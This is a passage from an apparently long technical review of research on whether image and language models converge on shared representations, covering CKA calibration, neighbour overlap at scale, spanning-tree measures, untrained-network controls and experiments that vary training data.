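Raw similarity scores between two networks can rise with the networks' size even if they have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) attributes this to the networks' width and depth.

Width is how many numbers each vector contains. Random vectors with many numbers are nearly at right angles to one another, so each has a large inner product with itself and a small one with every other. Both models' tables then have large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so the tables match. For two unrelated sets of random vectors, the expected CKA is roughly d/(n + d), where d is the width and n is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.11 for vectors of 128 numbers and 0.5 for vectors of 1,024.

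Width also distorts CKA when the models do share something. Gröger and colleagues prove this for a simple random model in which two networks share a fixed part of their signal. If the number of inputs stays the same and the vectors get wider, CKA approaches 1, however small the shared part is. But the chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) at any width.

Researchers often report only the best match between layers, which gives deeper networks more chances to score high by luck. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers each allow 2,304. In a simulation with random, unrelated layers, the best CKA score was higher for 128-layer networks than for two-layer networks.

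Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring chance directly. They shuffle the captions so that each picture is paired with a random one, calculate the score again, and repeat this a few hundred times. The threshold τ is a value that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

s_cal = max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

For example, a raw score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.2 becomes 0.25. A perfect score is still 1, and anything at or below the threshold becomes zero. This procedure is called null calibration. If the reported score is the best over all layers, researchers have to repeat that search for each shuffle, using the same shuffled captions for every layer.

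### What remained after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison by pairing each of 12 language models with each of 17 image networks, 204 pairs in all. They correlated each type of score with the language models' capability, before and after calibration.

| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
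| CKA with an unbiased estimator | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs of models agreed more than chance would produce, on both CKA and neighbour overlap. Calibration did not change that conclusion, but it weakened the evidence that better models agree more about the overall arrangement of the inputs. A correlation of 0.45 is still some evidence, but it is weaker than 204 pairs might suggest because they include only twelve language models.

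Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that networks are converging on which inputs are near each other, but not on a shared overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They found the same pattern with videos in place of pictures, provided the video network was large enough.

They also argue that the models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are. When they used a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close pairs of inputs, the scores for most pairs of models were no better than chance.

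This last test may be too narrow to detect much. It converts a distance r into a similarity of exp(−r²/2σ²), with σ = 0.1. If the vectors have length one, two inputs at a distance of 0.5 get a similarity of about four in a million, which leaves almost nothing to compare. When Gröger and colleagues set σ to 0.5 or more, the models again agreed more than chance would produce.

### The dispute over the best layers

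Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove a trend. Their argument depends on how the chance level of CKA varies from layer to layer. It grows with a layer's effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which its vectors vary. If two layers have effective dimensions D₁ and D₂, the average CKA after shuffling is

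√(D₁D₂) / (n − 1)

With 1,024 inputs and an effective dimension of 200 in both layers, the chance level is about 0.2. For neighbour overlap, the chance level is the same at every layer.

When researchers take the maximum over layers, the layers with the highest chance level set the threshold, and these may not be the layers that agree best. In BLOOMZ, a variant of BLOOM, chance level was usually highest in the first two layers, while agreement was mostly highest near the end of the network. Calibration therefore compared a score from one part of the network with the chance level of another. The best CKA rose from 0.336 in the smallest BLOOMZ model to 0.384 in the largest, but the threshold rose by about as much, from 0.135 to 0.184. When Shi and colleagues searched only the later half of the language model's layers, agreement relative to the threshold again rose with model size.

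They tested four families of language models against 17 image networks. The table gives the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA score, averaged over the image networks. A value of 1 means agreement rose with every increase in size, and −1 means it fell with every increase.

| Language models | Number of sizes | Best layers, raw | Best layers, calibrated | Middle layers, calibrated | Last layers, calibrated |
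|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 5 | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1 | 3 | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia | 7 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

At layers fixed in advance, calibrated CKA rose with model size in all four families. At the best layers, the result depended on whether the raw score or the threshold grew faster. From the smallest to the largest LLaMA-1 model, the threshold rose by 0.033 and the raw score by only 0.014, so the trend reversed. In Pythia the raw score grew faster, and the trend survived. Shi and colleagues had predicted that calibration would weaken the Pythia trend by at least 0.10, but the prediction was wrong.

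LLaMA-1 has the largest reversal, but it is also the hardest to interpret. With only three sizes, even a perfect trend would occur by chance one time in six. A mismatch between layers can't explain the reversal, because the best agreement and the highest chance level both occur late in these networks. Shi and colleagues expected the trend to keep its sign if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it still reversed, to −0.88.

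The unbiased version of CKA has an average chance level of zero at every layer. In LLaMA-1, it tended to fall with model size at the layers that agree most (−0.38) but rose at the middle and last layers. So agreement beyond chance may have shrunk in the layers that agree most while growing elsewhere. Whether these models are converging on a shared geometry then depends on which layers we compare.

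Shi and colleagues also dispute the explanation based on depth. In their networks, searching more layers hardly raised the maximum shuffled score, which was on average only 0.00006 above the average shuffled score of the layer pair with the highest chance level. A single layer with a high effective dimension affected the maximum far more than the number of layers did.

They also could not establish the contrast that Gröger and colleagues reported. Across 187 pairs of models, calibration lowered CKA's correlation with the language model's rank from 0.50 to 0.40, while the figure for neighbour overlap stayed at 0.51. The uncertainty was large enough that the true difference between these changes could be zero. The figure for unbiased CKA barely changed, from 0.37 to 0.36, whereas Gröger and colleagues found that it fell from 0.65 to −0.01. The two sets of models were not identical, but the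 reason for this discrepancy is still unknown.

One of Shi and colleagues' results does support the original contrast. When they varied the size of the image networks and looked only at the last layer, neighbour overlap rose with size (0.71), but CKA beyond chance did not (−0.04).

Even at fixed layers, a few extreme values can determine whether larger models seem to agree more or less. Huh and colleagues cut off the most extreme values in each representation before comparing models. Without that step, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layers reversed. After subtracting chance, the trend fell from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

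The evidence for neighbour overlap is still stronger than the evidence that models are converging on an overall geometry, which remains an open question. At the best layers, overlap rose with model size in all four families, both before and after calibration, although only weakly in LLaMA-1 (0.38). All four families date from 2022 or 2023, so these measurements don't cover the far more capable models released since.

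### Why neighbours might match when distances do not

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, develop the idea that models could agree on what attributes things have but disagree on how much each attribute matters. Suppose every object has a short list of attributes, such as "red", "has wheels" and "outdoors", and a network represents the object by adding up one vector for each attribute. Two objects that share most of their attributes will be close together in any such network. Exactly how close depends on the weight the network gives each attribute, which can vary with its training.

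Bangachev and colleagues prove that the number of shared attributes nearly determines which objects are close if the attribute vectors are almost at right angles and there is little noise. They looked for such attributes in real networks by training sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each representation as a sum of a few features from a long list. These features often agreed better between image and text networks than the original representations did.

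This resembles Wentworth's claim that the available abstractions form a discrete set. But researchers choose how many features an autoencoder lists and how many can be active for each input, so the autoencoders don't show that the world determines the list.

The same theory gives another reason why wider networks score higher on CKA. Wider vectors leave more room for the attribute vectors to be nearly at right angles, so the attributes interfere less and the models really agree more. In 30 networks, Bangachev and colleagues found that the attribute vectors were closer to right angles when the representations were wider. The representations themselves were not closer to right angles, which is evidence against the idea that the behaviour of random vectors explains the whole effect.

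Both effects could be present. Shuffling the captions measures the chance level in real networks without assuming that their vectors are random. Shi and colleagues found that this level varies with effective dimension rather than with width itself. If wider networks also agree more for the reason Bangachev and colleagues give, that increase should remain after calibration against the chance level.

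Some disagreement between models may be easy to remove. Bangachev and colleagues found that subtracting each model's average vector and rescaling all vectors to the same length consistently raised agreement. Other disagreement seems to come from a lack of data. They also found that language models agreed with networks designed to represent text more on common English words than on rare ones. The pattern was consistent with an error inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, which is how the error in an average shrinks as the sample grows.

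### From agreement to the world

Agreement beyond chance shows that something a picture shares with its caption affects both networks in similar ways. It doesn't show that the networks are converging on reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations of different kinds of data align, but rejects this further claim. Huh and colleagues define reality as a probability distribution over events, and the 2026 paper objects that representations can't converge on a distribution, because a distribution is not a representation. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but Huh and colleagues' theory also specifies the table of similarities that an ideal learner would have, and real representations can come closer to that table.

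It is harder to determine what the representations are about. Landau and Keren argue that similarity scores can't solve the disjunction problem, a long-standing puzzle in the philosophy of mind. Suppose a network has an internal state that occurs when it sees a dog, and also when it sees a fox at dusk. We could say that the state represents dogs and is sometimes inaccurate, or that it represents "dog or fox at dusk" and is always accurate. Finding the same state in a second network wouldn't help us choose. Landau and Keren suggest that researchers may need to examine how networks use their representations in tasks.

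The common factor could also be the people who took the pictures, wrote the captions, and wrote most of the text the language models learned from. Two networks might therefore agree because both have learned what humans find worth photographing and mentioning. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias in the design of the networks, because researchers often try to imitate human abilities and favour designs that run well on the available hardware.

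Their study of colour shows how hard it is to separate the world from human influence. They arranged colours by how often those colours appeared close together in small photographs, and arranged 20 colour words by their representations in language models. Both arrangements roughly matched a standard chart of how similar colours look to people, which is impressive because neither method used the chart to decide which colours were similar. But the chart describes human vision, the words are human categories, and the photographs came from cameras designed for human eyes. An observer with different colour receptors might have found a different arrangement in the same scenes.

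Two models can also beat the calibrated chance level without agreeing on much. Randomly shuffling captions will pair some portraits with descriptions of maps, so the models can beat chance just by telling portraits from maps. A more demanding test would shuffle captions only among pictures of the same kind. Gröger and colleagues already recommend shuffling within groups when the inputs are not independent, and the same method could show whether models also agree on differences within each group.

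## How fine the agreement between models goes

Two networks can group pictures into the same categories but differ on which pictures are most alike within a category. Suppose we have four captioned pictures: a saloon car from the front, a van from the side, a terrier sitting and a collie running. An image network and a language model that processes the captions both match car with car and dog with dog, so their nearest-neighbour overlap is 1. We then add a saloon from the side, a van from the front, a terrier running and a collie sitting. If the image network goes mainly by pose and the language model mainly by type, the image network now matches the front view of the saloon with the front view of the van, while the language model matches it with the side view of the saloon. The overlap falls to 0, although neither network has changed. If we compare three neighbours per picture instead of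 one, the overlap returns to 1, because in both models each picture's three nearest neighbours are the other three pictures in its category.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis comes from agreement at this coarse level. They tested this by giving the models many more pictures to choose from.

### From a thousand pictures to 15 million

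Huh and colleagues compared ten neighbours per picture among 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia. Koepke and colleagues kept those pictures as the queries but searched for each model's neighbours in larger sets, of up to a million Wikipedia pictures and 15 million from the wider web. They used DINOv2, an image network trained on pictures without captions, and the language model OpenLLaMA.

With ten neighbours, the overlap fell from 0.135 in the smallest set to 0.008 in the largest. With only the nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. An overlap of 0.008 means about one shared neighbour for every twelve pictures. This is still about 12,000 times the chance level, but identical representations would share every neighbour in a set of any size. Most of the remaining matches in the largest sets were near-duplicates that the researchers' filter had missed, such as the same photograph cropped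 a few pixels differently.

Overlap was much more stable between models that take the same type of input, staying between 0.35 and 0.62 as the set grew. Some of these pairs were two sizes of one model, which we would expect to agree. DINOv2 and the image half of CLIP are a fairer comparison because they were trained differently. Their overlap was lower than that between two sizes of DINOv2, but still far more stable than the overlap between image and text models.

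Koepke and colleagues checked several other explanations. The overlap still fell when they chose the best layers separately for each set size, used other models, or replaced the Wikipedia captions with descriptions of about 500 words. It also fell when they compared text with video or sound.

However, agreement was stable as the set grew when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the total. The original experiment had measured agreement at about this level, since it used ten neighbours out of 1,024. The same applies to Gröger and colleagues' conclusion that models converge on local neighbourhoods. In a set of 15 million pictures, a neighbourhood of 1% contains 150,000.

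Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse at least partly to this change of scale. In a larger set, an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the same score measures agreement over shorter distances. They measured how fast the overlap fell as a set of captioned photographs grew from 256 to 16,384. The last column below shows their slopes as the fall in overlap per doubling of the set.

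| Models compared | Slope (both scales logarithmic) | Fall in overlap per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Image network and language model | −0.57 | 33% |
| Two image networks | −0.21 | 14% |
| One language model, trained twice from different random starts | −0.01 | Under 1% |
| Chance | −1.00 | 50% |

We therefore can't compare a score from 15 million pictures directly with one from 1,024. But the disagreement over short distances is still real. As the distances shrink, agreement between image networks and language models falls much faster than agreement between two image networks. Koepke and colleagues also interpret the larger sets as a finer test, so the two groups disagree more about how to describe the measurements than about the measurements themselves.

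Neighbour overlap exaggerates disagreement when a collection has many images for each caption. Koepke and colleagues used a collection with twelve computer-generated images per caption. As they added these images, the overlap at ten neighbours fell from 0.119 to 0.012, because an image's nearest neighbours were now other images of the same caption, while the caption's nearest neighbours were still different captions. CKA, which compares all the similarities at once, stayed between 0.63 and 0.66, so the models' overall arrangements still matched about as well as before.

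### Do better language models still agree more?

Huh and colleagues found that better language models agree more with image networks. When Koepke and colleagues tested this on a set of a million pictures, the trend disappeared when they compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours, but returned when they compared the nearest 1% of the set. More capable models therefore seem to agree more about broad groupings, but not noticeably more about which individual pictures are most alike.

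Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the trend had continued in newer language models, using the original 1,024 pictures. They fitted a straight line to the 19 models from the original study and used it to predict the agreement of 36 newer ones. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the newer models' average, and negative for anything worse.

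The trend partly continued in the newer models when ability was measured by how well a model predicts ordinary text (R² = 0.49) or completes everyday descriptions (R² = 0.30). It failed when ability was measured by tests of science, general knowledge, logic and arithmetic, where R² ranged from −0.58 to −1.75. On these tests, the newer models were more capable than the old ones but agreed with DINOv2 no more than the best old ones did. Extra training to follow instructions or to reason doesn't explain this, because the trend also failed for newer models without such training. But the image networks were always versions of DINOv2, so agreement might have kept rising if the image networks had improved too.

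The captions may partly explain the levelling-off. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues tested 21 language models on several collections of captioned pictures. The correlation between general knowledge and agreement was 0.46 with the short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. Shortening these descriptions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so clean captions seem to matter more than long ones. Agreement also correlated with scores on science questions (0.73), but not significantly with scores on arithmetic problems, which have little to do with what a picture shows.

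This is good evidence that the relationship hasn't disappeared, but it doesn't show whether the best models have levelled off. The 21 models include old, weak ones, which could produce a strong correlation even if the newest models all agreed with image networks equally well. Herbst and colleagues also compared ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures, so their result is about coarse agreement.

### Where longer captions stop helping

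If language models disagree with image networks only because captions leave out detail, longer captions should remove the disagreement. Koepke and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. They had Gemini describe each photograph at several lengths, then compared the image network DINOv2 with 12 language models.

Agreement between image and language models rose with caption length up to 100 to 250 words, then levelled off. At that point it was 83–92% of the agreement between pairs of image networks when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by RSA, which compares the two models' rankings of all distances. Language models given the same captions agreed closely with one another at every length, so the captions did contain detail that these models represented consistently.

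CKA and RSA differ because CKA gives most weight to the few directions in which the representations vary most. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the top three directions in each model, RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75. Restoring all the other directions lowered it to 0.55 but changed CKA by only 0.01. Between two image networks or two language models, restoring them lowered RSA by no more than 0.02, so those directions contain more than noise. The finer detail seems to be similar among models of the same type but different between image and language models.

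Agreement about neighbours seems to need more than three directions. In the Wikipedia pictures, Herbst and colleagues found that about 100 of the language models' 1,536 to 5,120 directions were enough to preserve most of the overlap. With far fewer, the overlap collapsed.

Koepke and colleagues' figures only partly fit their summary that the models agree about categories but organize the detail within them differently. When they calculated RSA separately inside each category, agreement between images and text was 77–85% of the agreement between image networks. When they replaced each category with its average, RSA between images and text was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of image networks. Both percentages are much higher than the 51–58% for all pairs of photographs.

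The low overall score must therefore come mostly from pairs in different categories, which make up over 99% of the total. For instance, one model may place a particular photograph of a spaniel closer to a certain sofa, while another places it closer to a certain lamp. Huh and colleagues argued that such comparisons between unrelated things may not matter. If they are right, RSA overstates the importance of the disagreement. The collapse in neighbour overlap is better evidence of a difference that matters, because it concerns the most similar pictures.

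Koepke and colleagues describe their conclusion using the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *Umwelt*, the world as one kind of creature perceives it. A tick senses warmth and a bat senses echoes, and their perceived worlds may overlap only slightly. On this view, image and language models also have overlapping Umwelten. They share broad categories but organize their representations differently. A high similarity score means that we can translate between those representations, not that they are converging.

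The measurements support the idea that DINOv2 and the language models organize things differently but share a coarse structure. They give weaker evidence about the cause of the difference, because the models differ in their training tasks as well as in their type of input. The term Umwelt covers both explanations, since a creature's Umwelt depends on what it does as well as on what it senses. But better sensors would be more likely to remove a disagreement caused by the type of input than one caused by the training task.

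Even coarse agreement can be useful. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, matched pictures with captions without using any known pairs. Their method sorts each set into 30 clusters, matches the clusters whose arrangements are most alike, then looks for a rotation that aligns the two sets. On average, about 15% of the candidate captions ranked ahead of the correct one, which would be about 150 in a list of 1,000. Guessing would give 50%, and CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures, gave 0.06%. The shared geometry is therefore enough to find the right general subject but rarely the right caption.

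*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this mixture of shared and separate structure. The researchers invented pairs of languages whose grammars have the same upper levels but different lower ones, so that a sentence and its translation share an abstract plan but no words. Networks trained to predict the next word represented translations most similarly in their middle layers, where the theory locates the abstract plan. The representations never became identical, because a network still needs the details of its own language to choose the next word. Separate networks, each trained on one language, showed the same pattern, and the similarity was weaker when the languages shared fewer levels. The theory assumes that the data have a shared hierarchy and predicts what networks will do with it. It doesn't show that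 pictures and text have such a hierarchy, although the coarse agreement between image and text models is what we would expect if they did.

### Shared relations and shared distances

Koepke and colleagues distinguish coarse agreement from fine agreement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that it matters more whether models agree about which items are related or about how far apart they are. Two models can agree on the first without agreeing on the second. Gröger and colleagues had compared a local measure of relations (neighbour overlap) with global measures that depend on distances (such as CKA), so the contrast they found could have come from the difference between local and global or from the difference between relations and distances.

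You et al. therefore needed a global measure that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, directly or through intermediate items. For items at 0, 1, 5 and 6 on a line, the tree links 0 to 1, 1 to 5, and 5 to 6. The overlap between two models is the share of links their trees have in common.

You et al. tested 204 pairs of language models and image networks on the Wikipedia pictures. Every pair shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally rose with the models' size. It also closely tracked neighbour overlap, with a rank correlation of 0.968. They conclude that models are converging on global relations as well as local ones.

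They then gave each shared neighbour or link less credit if the two models disagreed about its length. If the lengths are d₁ and d₂, after adjusting for each model's overall scale, the weight is

w = exp(−|ln d₁ − ln d₂| / τ)

A smaller τ is stricter. When the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 for τ = 0.01. The average neighbour score fell to 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its original value at these three settings, and the spanning-tree score fell by similar amounts.

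Some fall was inevitable, since a stricter test can only lower the score. The figures for the first two settings suggest that the models' distances for shared neighbours typically differ by roughly 10% to 20%. The advantage of larger models also shrank as the test became stricter, which is more informative than the fall itself. Larger models share more relations, but there is weaker evidence that their distances also match more closely.

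Shi and colleagues object to the global half of this result because a spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. If it left one out, we could shorten the tree by adding that link and removing a longer one. In the example above, the links from 0 to 1 and from 5 to 6 join nearest neighbours, so only the link from 1 to 5 adds information about the larger arrangement.

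In 136 pairs of image and language models, about 88% of the shared links joined nearest neighbours. This explains why You and colleagues' two scores moved together so closely. The number of other shared links still exceeded chance in at least 93% of pairs, so the models agree about something beyond nearest neighbours. Convergence on global relations would require this part of the agreement to rise with model size, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that it does. You and colleagues acknowledge that a spanning tree captures only one kind of global structure.

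### Tests of different strength

Shi and colleagues think these studies seem to conflict largely because they apply tests of different strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Models that agree on every distance must also agree on the order of the distances. Models that agree on that order must also agree on every item's nearest neighbours and on the spanning tree. None of these steps works in reverse. Agreement on nearest neighbours doesn't guarantee agreement on the spanning tree, or vice versa.

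In Huh and colleagues' theory, ideal learners agree on every distance, which is the strongest of these tests. But their measurements used neighbour overlap, one of the weakest, and even a perfect score on it wouldn't show that models agree on distances.

Image and language models often disagree about which of two distances is longer. Shi and colleagues tested whether one model keeps the other's order of distances but stretches the long ones, which could explain why neighbour overlap is high while CKA is low. They fitted curves that convert one model's squared distances into the other's. Allowing any steadily rising curve, instead of a straight line, explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch, so stretching accounts for little of it.

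This weakens the most optimistic interpretation of You and colleagues' result, that all the relations are converging and only the scale differs. Even when we ignore the distances themselves, the models share some relations but differ on many others.

### What counts as the same representation

None of these tests defines how much agreement is enough for two models to have "the same" representation. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that nobody can assess whether the Platonic representation hypothesis is true until its supporters specify which transformations count as leaving a representation unchanged. The choice is easy for Fahrenheit and Celsius but less obvious for networks, where it can determine whether two models count as having the same representation.

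| Transformations that count as no change | What two networks must still share | Consequence for the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations, reflections and shifts | Every distance | Networks with different designs and training tasks will generally fail |
| These, and enlarging or shrinking everything equally | Angles and ratios of distances | Neighbour overlap and CKA come closest to testing this version |
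| Shifts and any reversible linear map | Which items lie on the same line or plane | With long enough vectors and few inputs, almost any two networks pass |

The last row shows why a linear map that fits well can be such weak evidence that two models have similar concepts. Yao and colleagues also point out that any claim of similarity depends on the inputs, since two networks could arrange one collection of pictures identically and another quite differently.

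Their demand seems reasonable, although Huh and colleagues' theory does imply an answer. Ideal learners should agree up to a rotation, because rotations leave their table of similarities unchanged and most other linear maps do not. This standard is strict, close to the first row, and no measurement suggests that image and language models meet it. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem uses a far looser standard than any in the table, counting two concepts as equivalent if each determines the other, however complicated the conversion. Two networks could meet that standard and share hardly any neighbours.

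### A shared coarse partition

Two observers' coarse-grainings can also agree at a coarse level and differ at a fine one. In the opening example, the image network sorts the eight pictures into four pairs by pose, and the language model sorts them into four pairs by type. Neither can work out the other's pairs from its own, but both can work out which pictures show cars and which show dogs. In Shi and colleagues' ordering, the division into cars and dogs is the finest common coarsening, which is the most detailed sorting that both observers can derive from their own pairs.

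Information theory gives the same result. Each network's sorting provides 2 bits of information about which of the eight pictures it is looking at. The networks share one of these bits and their remaining bits are unrelated, so the two sortings together provide all 3 bits needed to identify the picture.

Image and language models appear to sort things into the same broad groups but to divide those groups differently. This falls between the two patterns in the gas examples. Bob's description of the argon was a coarser version of Alice's, while Rovelli's observers of coloured and charged balls had no shared summary. If so, more detailed training on either pictures or text could improve each model's predictions without making their finest distinctions more alike.

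Real networks place items at graded distances instead of sorting them into groups, so agreement between models may not end at a definite level of detail. If Wentworth is right that the available abstractions form a discrete set, neighbour overlap should hold steady until the neighbourhoods become smaller than a shared category, and then drop. If concepts shift gradually with a learner's senses and goals, the overlap should decline gradually as the neighbourhoods shrink. But categories vary greatly in size, so an average over thousands of pictures could decline smoothly in either case.

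## Experiments that change what the learner sees and how it is trained

Image and language models may agree because of what the world contains or because of what people choose to photograph and describe. Similarity scores can't distinguish between these explanations, since nearly all the models in the last two sections learned from pictures and text that people put on the internet.

According to the shared-data explanation, networks agree because they learn from the same people. The data come from the scale at which people live, so they contain many chairs and dogs but few quarks or galaxies. People designed the cameras and chose where to point them. Most networks also share biases from their design, such as a preference for simple solutions. Adding more datasets wouldn't remove these influences, because people also built the satellites and medical scanners and chose what to examine with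 them.

This explanation doesn't entirely conflict with the natural abstraction hypothesis. People write about dogs partly because there are dogs, so human selection can pass on the world's structure as well as distort it. The disagreement is about what would happen if the data, the instruments or the network's design changed, which researchers can test by changing one at a time.

### Networks that have learned nothing

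The simplest control is to test models that have not been trained. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 problems in science, mathematics, common sense and common misconceptions to 14 language models and to untrained copies, which had the same designs but random numbers in place of learned ones. The untrained models agreed with one another more than the trained ones did.

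| Models compared | CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Trained | 0.612 | 0.435 |

Usama and Chang conclude that models start out alike because they share an architecture, and that training makes them less similar. If so, much of the similarity between trained language models predates their training.

Wide vectors raise the CKA score expected by chance, which could explain much of the untrained score. Unrelated random vectors of 4,096 numbers, a common width for models of this size, should score about 0.84 on 800 inputs. Training may also lower the chance level, which must be far below 0.84 in the later layers of the trained models because CKA averaged only 0.274 there. Some of the drop from 0.864 to 0.612 may therefore reflect a lower chance level rather than a loss of real agreement. Usama and Chang acknowledge that CKA is sensitive to the ratio of inputs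 to features, but they don't report a calibrated score.

Width can't explain the neighbour overlap, whose chance level here is only about 1%. The untrained models do represent the same problems as similar, probably because they all received the same text. A wide network with random weights scrambles its input but roughly preserves which inputs are close together, so two problems that share many words would be close together in every untrained model.

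If this is right, the untrained control matters most when both networks receive the same kind of input. An untrained image network and an untrained language model have no common input to preserve, so we would expect their agreement to be close to chance. Usama and Chang tested only language models, so this is still a prediction. If it holds, an overlap of 0.16 between pictures and captions could be better evidence of learning than an overlap of 0.435 between two language models.

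Usama and Chang also found that agreement is not a reliable sign of success. The trained models had a CKA of 0.897 on problems that most of them got wrong and 0.830 on problems that most got right. Each figure comes from only about 200 problems, which further raises the CKA expected by chance, but neighbour overlap showed the same pattern (0.645 and 0.584). Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. They suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to resemble one another, while common-sense questions can be answered in many ways. They thought of this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. If it holds, success would lead to convergence only on problems with few good solutions.

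### One network, three kinds of image

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of DINOv3, an image network that learns without labels, from scratch on different kinds of images. One copy learned from people's photographs, including Instagram posts and street views, another from satellite images, and the third from microscope images of cells. The copies had the same design, and each trained on 10 million images for the same number of steps.

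The researchers then showed ordinary photographs to all three networks and compared their responses with recordings of human brains. Eight people had viewed photographs in an MRI scanner, and four had done so while sensors measured their brains' magnetic fields. For each network, Raugel and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's numbers to the brain activity. Because a flexible map can fit almost anything, they tested it on photographs they had not used to fit it. They scored the map by how well its predictions correlated with the real activity.

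All three networks became more brain-like during training, but the one trained on people's photographs scored highest in the end. It outscored the others in most of the brain regions tested, from the primary visual cortex to parts of the prefrontal cortex.

The correlations were small. In the largest DINOv3 model, which was trained on 1.7 billion photographs, the average correlation across the brain was 0.09 after training, and a third of that (0.03) was already present before training. The correlation at the best location was higher, reaching 0.45.

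These results give some support to each explanation. Pictures of cells contain no faces or furniture, so people's taste in photographs can't be the only reason a trained network resembles the brain. Raugel and colleagues suggest that very different kinds of image share simple statistics, which are enough to produce the early stages of vision. This is far from showing that all three networks would learn the concept of a dog. The shared-data explanation predicts the advantage of training on people's photographs.

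The test used ordinary photographs, which were familiar to only one of the networks. The others may have scored lower for that reason, and not because their concepts were different. Human brains are also not a neutral standard, because they learn from human surroundings. A network could represent aerial views of landscapes very well and still poorly predict the brain responses of someone who has always seen landscapes from the ground.

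Larger versions of DINOv3 were slightly more brain-like, with scores rising from 0.096 for the smallest to 0.107 for the second largest. This is weak evidence of convergence, because a larger network also gives the linear map more inputs. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared language models with MRI recordings and judged that the results supported the Platonic representation hypothesis. But they also describe a study by Lin and colleagues that compared each trained model with an untrained one of the same design and width. With that control, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

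### When the networks need different information

In *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025) changed both what networks see and what they need to know. They invented data made of yes-or-no features and gave two networks different but overlapping sets of these features. They trained each network separately to predict a label that depended on eight features, and varied how many of the eight appeared in both sets.

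The highest CKA the networks reached fell as the label depended more on features that only one of them received as input. This is close to an experimental version of the game with black and white pixels, in which players with different goals were expected to form different categories. The researchers chose which features determined the label, so the networks' agreement depended on their task as well as their inputs.

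In another test, the researchers passed one network's input through a complicated but reversible transformation. Making that network deeper helped it undo the transformation and raised agreement when the label depended mostly on shared features, but made little difference when the label depended mostly on unshared ones. Greater ability can therefore help when two learners receive the same information in different forms, but not when they need different information.

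More accurate networks also didn't always agree more. When all the relevant features were shared, agreement and accuracy rose together. As fewer were shared, the typical correlation between agreement and accuracy fell towards zero, and in some cases it became negative. Deeper networks still predicted the label more accurately, even when they weren't converging.

Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found a similar contrast in real data. When networks learned to recognise digits from pictures and from recordings of people saying them, the correlation between agreement and accuracy was at least 0.94. Either source reveals the digit, so almost all the relevant information is shared. In four collections of video clips, networks had to detect emotion, humour or sarcasm from the pictures, sound or words. The correlations there ranged from −0.38 to 0.53, and 13 of the 24 were negative.

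They then damaged the Wikipedia pictures and captions that Huh and colleagues had used, deleting letters and replacing pixels with noise. With 5% of each damaged, better language models still agreed more with image networks. With 25% damaged, that relationship disappeared. This test is less informative than the one with invented data because the networks had already finished training, so it shows how they respond to damaged data but not what they would have learned from it.

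*To Align or Not to Align* (2025) describes an experiment that rewarded pairs of networks for having similar representations. When most of the relevant information was available to only one network, both became steadily less accurate as the reward for similarity increased, so some of the differences between their representations had evidently been useful.

These results fit the theorems on translation, which apply only to what two learners both observe. The results don't show whether the world or human selection determines how much information pictures and text share. In the synthetic data, the researchers chose how much was shared.

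### Learning to predict the results of actions

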